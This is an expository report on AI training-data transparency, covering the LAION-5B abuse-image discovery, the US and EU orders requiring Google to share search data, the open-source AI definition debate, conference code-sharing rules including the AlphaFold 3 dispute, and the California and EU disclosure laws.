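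In September 2023, a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the public dataset LAION-5B told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that it might contain images of child sexual abuse, according to Fortune (2023). Because possessing such images is a crime, Thiel's team compared the digital fingerprints of images in the dataset with those of known abuse images instead of viewing them. That December, 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the team had found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside child-protection specialists had confirmed 1,008. LAION, which had said that it filtered out illegal content before releasing data, withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M.

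LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with help from anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain. These included the 1,008 links from the Stanford report. The Decoder notes that many of the removed links were probably dead already and no longer led to abuse images.

Publication made this correction possible by letting someone with no official role examine the dataset and raise the alarm without needing anyone's permission. It also did some harm, because for almost two years anyone could download a list that included working links to abuse images, and LAION could not recall the copies. Thiel praised the cleaned version but also wanted developers to withdraw models trained on the original, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

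Companies that collect images from the web may hold the same material, but outsiders can't check, so the discovery of child abuse images in a public dataset doesn't show that public datasets are worse than private ones. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of a wider problem, which is that developers often lack clear records of their training data or don't share them.

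The check did not require the dataset to be public, though. A child-protection body could run the same fingerprint comparison on a company's private dataset, under the kind of secure inspection covered in a later section. Inspectors would probably find known abuse images just as well, but they would be less likely to find problems that nobody had asked them to look for.

Problems can also go unfixed after they are found. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M and found that harmless words, such as those for women of particular ethnic groups, often brought up pornographic images. A few months later, LAION released the much larger LAION-5B, with warnings and labels for sexual content. It withdrew both datasets only when outsiders found illegal images.

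### People whose work and photographs are in the data

Publication also helps people find out whether a company used their work. The German photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in LAION's data and sued. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION because European law lets research organisations copy works to analyse them. Kneschke did not first have to prove in court that LAION had copied his picture, whereas the writers who sued Anthropic needed access to company records to learn the details of what it had downloaded.

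This argument supports publishing only a list of the works. A novelist who objects to a company copying her book would object even more if the company had to put the book online for everyone. A law requiring companies to publish everything would have to override the rights it was meant to protect.

LAION's method of publishing links avoids most of this difficulty, but web pages disappear, so a team that downloads the images in 2026 gets a different dataset from a team that did so in 2022. The method also can't cover licensed news archives or users' conversations with a chatbot, because they have no public address to link to.

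Privacy is a reason both for and against publication. In 2024, Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some with captions or links that gave their names. The families could not have known the photographs were there if the dataset had been private. But publishing it also gave strangers an index for finding them. Publishing a company's user chats would do far more damage, and nobody in the debate seriously proposes that.

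### The case for sharing with rivals

The economic argument for a mandate is about competition rather than checking research. *A Big Choice for Big Tech* (2018), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge, argues that a few companies dominate digital markets and should have to share data with their competitors. Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this a "progressive data-sharing mandate" because, as with a progressive income tax, a company's obligation would increase as its market share grew.

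The argument for mandatory sharing starts from a feedback loop. A search engine learns which answers were useful from what people click and how they correct their typing. The company uses this record to improve the product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. *Why Data Should Be Shared* (Mayer-Schönberger, 2025) gives the example of Google's spellchecker, which learned from the typing errors of billions of users when no competitor had anything similar.

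Mayer-Schönberger thinks sharing would work better than breaking companies up. He told MIT Technology Review that splitting Google would make its search engine worse without making it easier for start-ups to build good alternatives. Under his proposal, companies would remove personal details from the data and pass it directly to competitors. The data would not become public, so scientists would benefit only if they worked for one of the competitors.

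There is some evidence that the feedback loop matters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in its case against Google, cites a court finding that extra searches have helped to make Microsoft's search engine, Bing, nearly as good as Google on Windows desktops. Bing gets those searches because it is the default in the browser that comes with Windows.

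Mayer-Schönberger also cites surveys in which at least 80% of the data that organisations collect goes unused. This is a weaker argument for sharing, because much of the unused data may be worthless to anyone else.

The feedback loop is also a better argument for sharing user data than for sharing training text. A competitor can't collect the clicks of another company's users, but it can collect public web pages, though not always easily, since many large sites allow only a few companies' crawlers.

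### Would companies still invest in data?

The main economic objection is that companies will spend less on data if they have to give it away. Whether that is right depends on how much the data costs to collect and how soon the company must share it.

The invented crop-disease company from an earlier section earns an extra $5 million a year from its five million labelled photographs. Suppose the photographs cost $15 million to collect and the extra profit ends when rivals get copies. If the company must share them after two years, it earns $10 million and would have done better not to collect them. If it must share them after five years, it earns $25 million, which is more than the photographs cost. A mandate with a long enough delay would therefore do less harm, but regulators would have to guess the right delay for every kind of dataset.

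Search data is different because Google gets it as a by-product of running a search engine, and would go on recording clicks even if it had to share them. A mandate could still weaken Google's incentive to improve its search engine. *Regulating Data on Digital Platforms*, a research summary by Platform Papers, argues that a dominant company that improves its product attracts more users and collects more data, but if it must share that data, its rivals benefit too.

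Consumers may still benefit from mandatory sharing. In *Should tech giants be forced to share data?*, economists at the Toulouse School of Economics modelled competition between a large company with many linked products and smaller specialists. Sharing generally served consumers better than restricting how the large company could use its data, because sharing improved the smaller companies' products while restrictions mainly made the large company's products worse. These results are theoretical, and no country has yet enforced such a mandate long enough to test them.

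### Trade secrets and the right to keep them

Companies also object that a mandate would destroy their trade secrets. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California over a law that requires only a summary of training data (covered in a later section). According to Simpson, the company argued in *xAI v. Bonta* that datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" and called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed.

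The argument that disclosure helps competitors is much stronger against a duty to publish the whole dataset than against a duty to publish a summary. A competitor could start training on a full copy the same day, but it couldn't rebuild the dataset from a paragraph about its sources.

American constitutional law might also make a broad mandate expensive. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that the government may owe compensation when it discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep, but not if the company knew the disclosure rules when it handed over the data. By that reasoning, a rule announced in advance for future datasets would probably be safer than one for datasets that companies already hold. But the comparison may not hold, because Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell pesticides, and AI companies in the United States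 need no similar permission.

### Is a model open source if its data is only described?

A related dispute is over what "open source" should mean for AI. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, a developer must release the model's weights and the code for training and running it, but does not have to release the training data. The developer must instead provide the detailed data recipe mentioned in an earlier section, including where to get any of the data that is public or for sale.

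The Initiative mainly argues that some data can't legally be shared. A hospital that trains a model on patients' scans could never call it open source if the term required publishing the scans. Copyright law also differs between countries, so a developer might be allowed to publish a dataset in one but not another. And people who have a model's weights can adapt it by training it further on their own data, without the original dataset.

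Critics reply that the definition gives up what made open source valuable. For ordinary software, the source code is the version that programmers read and change, and they think training data plays the same part in AI. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, said the definition erodes the meaning of "open source". The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to study and change software, said a machine learning program isn't free unless its training data is free too. But it accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records.

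Each side is partly right about what users need. If the tomato team from the first section had mislabelled a thousand photographs, someone with only the weights could train the model further and might correct many of its mistakes. But they would need the dataset to find the wrong labels and retrain the model without them. Someone looking for bias or deliberately planted behaviour would have the same difficulty.

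A strict rule would also make a model's status depend on events its developer doesn't control. When LAION-5B was withdrawn for eight months, a model trained on it would have stopped being open source. Once the cleaned version was released, the model would have been only approximately open source, because the new dataset wasn't identical to the original.

Meta objected from the opposite direction, saying there was no single definition of open-source AI. It calls its Llama models open source although it restricts their use and doesn't publish their training data.

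So far, whether developers must share their data or only describe it has mattered less in practice than in principle. The models that passed the Initiative's trial in 2024, such as OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, had been trained on data that developers had made public. Llama 2 and xAI's Grok failed. In September 2026, the Initiative's definition still required a description, and Mozilla found no major open release that met it. The dispute is therefore mostly about models whose data is thoroughly described but private, which few developers have made.

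The best compromise would be to require developers to publish whatever data they lawfully can and describe the rest. The Initiative's definition comes fairly close, since it requires a list of public sources. The definition is weakest on data that nobody else can obtain, because outsiders can't tell whether the description is complete.

### The American order to share search data

The United States has ordered one company to share data, as a penalty for breaking competition law. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In September 2025, he ruled that Google must share data with competitors, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The final judgment followed in December.

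Google must provide a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, the catalogue of web pages that a search engine looks through. This should help competitors start building their own indexes. Google must also provide data about what users do. According to the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group worried about the privacy risks, this covers searches, clicks and how long people stay on a page, and Google must supply it on a continuing basis.

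Google must share what it learned from users because of its illegal conduct, but not its advertising data or data that is mainly the result of its own engineering. Mehta narrowed the government's proposal so that it would have less effect on companies' incentives to innovate. The line he drew is similar to the one between search clicks and the crop-disease photographs.

Only "qualified competitors" can get the data. They must meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to invest in competing with Google. Companies that make AI chatbots may qualify. Google will be paid for the data, and a committee of independent experts will advise on who qualifies and how to protect users' privacy.

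Competitors can also show Google's search results to their own users for five years while they build something better. They may do this for at most 40% of searches in the first year, and the limit falls each year after that.

Google has appealed, arguing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, that the court should have worked out how much competitors would have gained without Google's illegal contracts and restored only that much. The government replies that nobody can work out, after more than a decade, what the market would have been, and that earlier rulings don't require it. The government has also appealed, because it wants to stop Google from paying to be the default.

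Google also asked Mehta to suspend the sharing until the appeal is decided. It said that the order would give competitors "vast amounts" of its proprietary information and endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. In May 2026, Mehta refused for the time being because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do, MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. By late October, the appeals court had not set a hearing date.

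### The European order

In the European Union, Google must share search data even if it has done nothing illegal. The Digital Markets Act puts duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give other search engines data on what users search for, which results they see and in what order, and what they click. The terms must be fair, and the gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data.

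Google began offering such a dataset in March 2024, but only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, describes the offer in its account of the European Commission's decision. The data included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of distinct searches and 30% to 40% of all searches by volume. The data was about four and a half months old on average when it arrived, and a full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

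The two percentages differ because Google's anonymisation kept common searches such as "weather", which every search engine gets often, and removed nearly all the rare ones. This mattered a lot because smaller search engines need help most with rare searches, which few of their own users type.

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do, and issued its decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes three steps that Google must take to hide users' identities:

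1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily tell which searches came from the same person.
2. It deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses or passwords.
3. It makes details such as location less exact, and deletes more searches where necessary, until every user shares the same location, device type and language with at least 999 others. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

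Contracts also require recipients to keep the data separate from their other data, not to try to identify anyone, and to pass an independent audit before they receive any data and every year afterwards. To qualify, recipients need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must have run a search engine there for two years, or be a new company with more than €50 million in investment. Chatbots that search the web are eligible, although Google argued that they are not search engines. Google may charge the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return.

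| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Why Google must share | It broke competition law | It is a gatekeeper |
| What it must share | One-time index data and continuing data about users | Continuing data about searches, results and clicks |
| Who can receive it | Approved competitors, including some AI companies | Audited search engines, including some chatbots |
| Privacy protection | Standards that an expert committee recommends | Three technical steps, contracts and yearly audits |
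| Position in late 2026 | Under appeal | Under appeal, with the price due by January 2027 |

Google says that the protection is too weak. In April 2026, it told a Politico newsletter that its security team had needed less than two hours to defeat the Commission's proposed method and link searches to named people. That claim was about a draft, which the Commission revised after several rounds of testing. The warning is still serious, because the groups of 1,000 hide who typed a search but not its text. A search made up of ordinary words could still reveal something about a person to someone who already knows some of the facts.

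Google's parent company, Alphabet, contacted more than 60 outside people and organisations about the consultation on the draft and paid several of those who responded, according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's decision. The Commission said it judged every response on its merits.

In late September 2026, Google challenged the order in an EU court and asked the court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). In July, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had said the order would expose Europeans' searches to unfamiliar companies without users' consent and put trade secrets at risk, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The consent objection applies to almost any compulsory sharing of user data. The trade-secret objection is weaker,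 because the order doesn't cover Google's algorithms.

Neither order is a precedent for making AI companies hand over their training data. Both apply to a single dominant company and cover records of what its users did. The European order also forbids recipients to use the data to train general-purpose AI models. AI companies could benefit from the orders. OpenAI, for example, discloses very little about its own training data but could apply for Google's search data.

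### From full release to a description

The options differ in how much data leaves the company and what outsiders can do with it. The table lists them from most to least open.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the whole dataset | Search it, correct it and train on it | Often illegal for copied or licensed work, and impossible to undo |
| Publish links and the steps for processing the data | Look for particular works and rebuild much of the dataset | Links break, and private data has none |
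| Give copies to chosen rivals under contract | Improve competing products | The public can't check anything |
| Let inspectors search the data under secure conditions | Look for illegal images or test questions | Inspectors may miss what they weren't asked to find |
| Publish a description | Learn what kinds of sources the company used | Nobody can tell whether it is accurate |

Full release is best for science, and companies should choose it when they own the data and it contains nothing personal, as with photographs of tomato leaves. It is a poor general rule for the datasets behind large language models because they mix copyrighted, licensed and personal material. Most outsiders also couldn't reproduce these models from the data alone.

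For those models, the best rule would combine links to public sources with inspection of the rest. The links would let authors and photographers look for their work, and inspectors could check the private data for abuse images and copied test questions. A description alone is better than nothing, but it depends on the company's honesty. Companies should have to share data with rivals only when they are dominant and hold data that others can't collect. Regulators should wait to see whether Google's search data helps its competitors before they extend that requirement to others.

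Even if a company published a complete list of links, attackers could still tamper with the data through expired web addresses, as described earlier. Companies could reduce this risk by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file along with its link, so that anyone who downloads the file can check whether it has changed.

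## What can conferences and journals require of company authors?

Conferences and journals can set any conditions for publication, but few require authors to share code. The main AI conferences only encourage it. The checklists they introduced have probably not made authors share code much faster, although the only large test is too crude to settle the question. Journals with stricter written rules sometimes make exceptions for companies. In 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without its code, and the company released the code six months later, after more than a thousand scientists protested.

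### The current rules

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules of the main AI conferences. Authors must complete a reproducibility checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. One item is whether the paper provides open access to its code and data. Authors may answer no if they briefly explain why. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless its main contribution depends on the code, as with a new open-source benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

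Another item, which is harder to decline, requires authors to disclose enough for others to reproduce their main results, whether or not they share code. If they present a new language model, they can explain how to rebuild it or let researchers use a copy that runs on the company's computers. The company may limit this access to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". So a company can publish a paper at NeurIPS about a model while keeping its weights, training code and training data private. Outsiders could check the model's test scores but not the company's account of how it achieved them.

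NeurIPS (2026) also lists acceptable reasons for submitting code that others can't run in its handbook for authors. The code may need special hardware, or it may depend on software that isn't free or open source, as long as that software doesn't contain the method the paper presents as new. A company that submits code can therefore leave out its internal tools but not the new method. The NeurIPS policy for 2020 also let authors submit a rewritten version instead of the code they had run. Such rules largely answer Google's objection in the dispute over its breast-cancer system that its code depended on internal tools. Reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and may not give it to a language model that the conference hasn't approved.

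| Venue | What authors must do | When they may withhold code or data |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (main track) | Complete the checklist and give others a way to reproduce or verify the main results | Whenever they give a proper reason |
| ICML | Nothing, though code counts in a paper's favour | Always |
| *Nature* | Make code and data available to readers | When the editors allow an exception |
| ICSME (software engineering) | Share, or explain why not | For example, when a company's data is confidential |

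ICML says it will consider "easy availability of code" when deciding which papers to accept, but reviewers don't have to open the files, and a reviewer who never looks at the code can't give much credit for it. ICSME doesn't expect its reviewers to run code either, but they check whether the files contain what the authors promised.

Some venues are stricter. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the database conference VLDB requires authors to submit code. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and evaluations, which treats any data and code as part of the submission and asks for them in final form by the paper deadline.

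### What company authors did when code was voluntary

NeurIPS introduced its code policy in 2019, along with the checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, the organisers expected but did not require code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, the conference's own review, lists the objections they heard. Some authors had confidential data, and some company researchers said their software contained intellectual property or relied on proprietary libraries.

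Most company authors shared code anyway, but they usually left it out of the version that reviewers saw and reported adding it to the final version. The review sorted papers by the employers of their first and last authors. Academics were more likely to release code overall. Papers by company authors had a higher acceptance rate than academics' papers, so leaving the code out at first didn't seem to hurt them.

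These figures come largely from authors' own answers. Among papers whose authors said they had included code with the first version, at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 71.5%. Some of the remaining authors may have answered wrongly, but some reviewers may not have noticed the code.

Late release protects a company's head start, but then nobody checks the code during review. Reviewers seem to want code. In a survey after the review period, they reported 5,298 cases in which a paper came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, the paper came without code and the reviewer wished it had been included.

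The review concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being, because the share of accepted papers with code had risen from under 50% to nearly 75% in a year. That conclusion now looks weaker, because more careful counts have found a smaller share and the rise seems to have stopped.

### Whether checklists make a difference

AAAI and IJCAI followed NeurIPS with checklists in 2021, and ICML did so in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has only invited authors to add a statement on reproducibility. Coakley and colleagues tested whether papers improved faster after these changes. For each of their seven items at each of the five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before the change and another to the years after it. They reasoned that an effective checklist would make the second line steeper.

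The second line was steeper in only 15 of the 35 comparisons. A fair coin tossed 35 times would land heads at least that often about 84% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that checklists sped up improvement. Hardware reporting was the exception, with a steeper second line at all five conferences. The table compares hardware with open code, in percentage points gained per year.

| Conference (year of change) | Open code, before | Open code, after | Hardware, before | Hardware, after |
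|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (2019) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| AAAI (2021) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| IJCAI (2021) | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| ICLR (2022) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ICML (2023) | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

A checklist may work as a reminder. Naming the computer chips takes one sentence and reveals little, so an author who had forgotten will add it, while an author whose employer forbids releasing code will still answer no. But listing software versions is just as easy, and reporting of them improved faster at only three of the five conferences.

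The test can't show that checklists are useless, because a checklist could raise code sharing without making the second line steeper. Suppose the share of papers with code at a conference rises by five points a year until it reaches 40%. The conference then adopts a checklist, and the share jumps to 55% in the first year and rises by four points a year after that. Sharing is now well above the old trend, but the test would show a slowdown because the jump falls between the two lines.

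There are other reasons for caution:

- Some items, such as the use of open datasets, had little room left to improve.
- ICML's second line rests on only two years of papers.
- Researchers submit to several of these conferences, so habits they learned from the NeurIPS checklist in 2019 may have improved the AAAI papers of 2020, which count as "before".
- Authors who dislike a checklist can submit elsewhere, as Coakley and colleagues point out.

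The test also gives the same weight to a tiny slowdown, such as AAAI's on open code, as to the large gain in hardware reporting at NeurIPS. Five of the seven items improved faster at NeurIPS, the first conference to adopt a checklist, compared with ten of 28 at the other four conferences together. The NeurIPS review notes that CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made trial reports more complete. The test therefore makes a large, general effect on code sharing unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

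### Badges and published reproductions

Venues can also reward authors who share. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) awards badges to papers whose authors release data, code or both, and to papers that others have independently reproduced. The pattern-recognition conference ICPR has offered a similar badge since 2016. Its special reviewers examine the code only after the conference has accepted the paper, so a company can ignore the badge without hurting its paper's chances of acceptance.

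JAIR also publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test its claims. Unlike a badge, a report doesn't depend on the original authors' cooperation, so outsiders can rebuild a company's method and publish what they find even if the company keeps its code private.

The challenge at NeurIPS 2019 worked the same way. Participants signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, about one in eight, and reviewers examined 84 of their reports. Many participants were students doing the work as a course project. In 2026, the challenge became an official part of the conference, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that researchers had little reason to do such studies when the field mainly rewards new methods. Authors must first have their study accepted by the journal TMLR. Failed reproductions are as welcome as successful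 ones. Even for these studies, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

Published reproductions put most pressure on companies whose methods are cheap to rebuild, which flagship models are not.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as DNA or a possible drug. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the system to look for new drugs, described it in *Nature* in May 2024. DeepMind had shared the code of AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only pseudocode and a website where scientists could request a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial use.

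*Nature*'s policy requires authors to make code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications", as the GGR Newsletter quotes it. The journal didn't enforce this policy for DeepMind, even during review. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed DeepMind's paper, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

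Dunbrack and nine other scientists protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a company shouldn't get the prestige of a journal article for work that others can't reproduce. They thought what DeepMind had disclosed was suitable for an announcement on its website. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN.

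*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision by telling Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when authors don't release code, including biosecurity, and works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode. The journal's editorial *AlphaFold3* (2024) also defended it, arguing that companies fund much of the world's research and often don't publish it, so journals should work with them to bring more of it into peer review.

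The biosecurity argument is weak in this case because DeepMind had not given biosecurity as its reason, as an opinion article in the science magazine *Undark* points out. The company had said that the website balanced scientists' access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The editorial's argument is stronger, because DeepMind might otherwise have published less. But it doesn't explain why Dunbrack couldn't see the code in confidence, which would have been a small burden on the company and would have made the review more meaningful.

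DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. The release included code for running the model but not for training it, and anyone could download it for non-commercial use. Only academic scientists could get the weights, and they had to apply. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a University of California mailing list, Goddard (2024) told colleagues to expect approval in two or three days.

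Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode soon after the paper appeared. The Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released similar models before DeepMind released its code. Within days of DeepMind's release, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies may also use. AlQuraishi's group and its partners released a preview of their version, OpenFold3, in October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes it as an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3.

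These rebuilt models show that the pseudocode was more useful than critics had feared. Rebuilding was feasible because DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 largely on a public archive of protein structures. The same approach would fail for a model trained on private data. The rebuilt models also came months too late to help the paper's reviewers or the first scientists who wanted to test its claims.

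### Checking results without the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a check for papers whose authors can't or won't release code. Authors would submit two things with the paper, and the conference would publish a rating of whether these match the paper's claims.

The first is the experiment log, a record that standard software keeps as a model trains. It covers the amount of data, the size of the model, the settings and how the model's errors fell during training. A reviewer can use the log to catch inconsistencies. Suppose the tomato team from the first section says it trained on 40,000 photographs, went through them 20 times and used 100 photographs in each step. That should take 8,000 steps. If the log shows 10,000, the team trained on 50,000 photographs each time, which is the whole collection, including the test photographs.

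Second, conferences and journals can require a file of the model's answers, along with the correct answers and the short program that computes the score. For the tomato study, the file would list the disease the model named for each test photograph. A reviewer runs the program and checks whether the score is 92%, without needing the model, its weights or its training code. Google's critics asked for nearly the same thing in the breast-cancer dispute.

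Five experienced reviewers tried the score check on two examples. The one with a short program took about five minutes, and the one with a longer program took 45 minutes to an hour. At a conference with 20,000 submissions, one check per paper would take about 1,700 to 20,000 hours. Real submissions would probably be messier than these examples, which the proposal's authors prepared.

Authors could decline if they gave a good reason, such as private data or very large files, but reviewers might then value the results less. Copyright would not be a good reason, because reviewers already have to keep submissions confidential.

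Authors could also cheat. Someone who has the correct answers can copy them, change 8% and submit a file that scores 92%. A few lines of code can produce a believable log. Even genuine files won't always show that test data leaked into training. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept these limits but argue that the check would still catch honest mistakes and make fraud harder to excuse, since someone who forges a file can't claim it was a mistake.

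Hicsonmez and colleagues would start with the logs because they are easier to check. They also think that logs raise few confidentiality problems, but this is doubtful for the largest companies. A log shows the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, which several of these companies now keep secret, and the proposal would make the logs public after acceptance. Companies would probably accept the score check more easily, especially on public test data, and conferences could require that alone.

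### When companies can publish elsewhere

Conferences and journals can impose requirements on companies only as long as companies want to publish with them. A company can instead announce its work on its own website, without reviewers or a checklist. OpenAI did this in February 2024 with Sora, a video-generation model, and said that its technical report left out the details of the model and how it was built.

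*Nature*'s editors gave this as a reason to be flexible. The Undark article instead argues that journals should hold companies to the same standards as everyone else. It suggests that DeepMind could have described AlphaFold 3 in a preprint or blog post until it was ready to release what others needed to reproduce the results. Readers would then have known that no journal had vouched for the work.

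Nobody knows how many company papers a strict rule would drive away. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by nearly 40% in 2019, so its new policy evidently didn't put many people off, but it left authors free to withhold code. A rule to share or explain, like ICSME's, combined with a compulsory score check, would require more of companies without forcing them to give up trade secrets. Coakley and colleagues also favour making sharing the default and having authors who can't share say why. Even a strict rule would apply only to the papers that companies submit, and they describe most of their flagship models in reports they publish themselves.

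## What do disclosure laws demand, and what have companies published under them?

California's AB 2013 and Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act both require companies to publicly describe their training data. Neither law requires them to release datasets or training code. Most of the largest developers have posted the required descriptions, but usually in such general terms that outsiders learn little. xAI is trying to overturn the California law in court.

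### What California requires

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. It covers any such system released since the start of 2022 that people in California can use, free or paid.

The developer must post documentation on its website. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, "developer" includes a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. The law sets no minimum size for the company or the model, so it may apply to many companies besides the leading laboratories. *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, gives shopping assistants and virtual try-on features as examples of what the law may cover.

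The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
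8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers that nobody can link to an individual
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used the datasets in development
12. whether it used synthetic data, which AI models generate

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and those built for national defence that only federal bodies can use.

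The bill was originally stricter. After opponents said it was too vague and would expose trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

AB 2013 has no enforcement provision. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or acted against any company. Private citizens can sue only if they lost money because a company failed to disclose, and they can't collect the penalties.

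Shen and colleagues point out that a company may be better off breaking this law than obeying it, because an honest description could lead to copyright suits. The settlement over Anthropic's pirated books cost about $3,000 per book. At that rate, a company that disclosed downloading 100,000 pirated books would risk a claim of about $300 million. If the company left the books out, the state would have to discover the omission, and a court would have to decide whether a misleading page counted as one violation or as one for each Californian who used the system.

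### What companies posted in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Google also wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising tools to Gemini. Anthropic's document is longer and, according to Shen and colleagues, the most detailed of the three. Tyler Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* compares it with the law's requirements. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic addressed five of the twelve topics.

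| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers | Public internet data, data from third parties, and data from users who opted in |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | May include protected material | May include protected material |
| When collected | Since about 2018, and continuing | Varies, with a reference to each model's own documentation |
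| When first used | 2021 | No date |

Johnston thinks "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024. In its posting, Anthropic had referred readers to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 for the collection period, but Johnston looked and didn't find the period there.

Some answers are evasive. The law requires companies to say whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information. Anthropic replied that its datasets may, to the extent that such information is present in its internet and third-party data, which would be true of almost any company. Johnston also criticises Anthropic for not mentioning that it had bought and scanned printed books. Anthropic could answer that the books fall under data from third parties, and it lists "physical texts" in a separate notice about model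 training. But someone who read only the California document wouldn't know that the company had scanned books.

Few companies seem likely to do better because, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), smaller developers were waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to set the pattern. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller company, does at least address the topics one by one, but it names no sources or owners and lists only broad categories of datasets: publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary.

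### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including the large language models behind chatbots. It requires them to write a detailed description of each model and publish a much shorter one.

The detailed description, called technical documentation, covers the model's design, how the company trained it, where the data came from and how much computing power it used. The company must keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Companies that build products on the model receive a smaller set of information. The public sees neither, and the AI Office must protect trade secrets.

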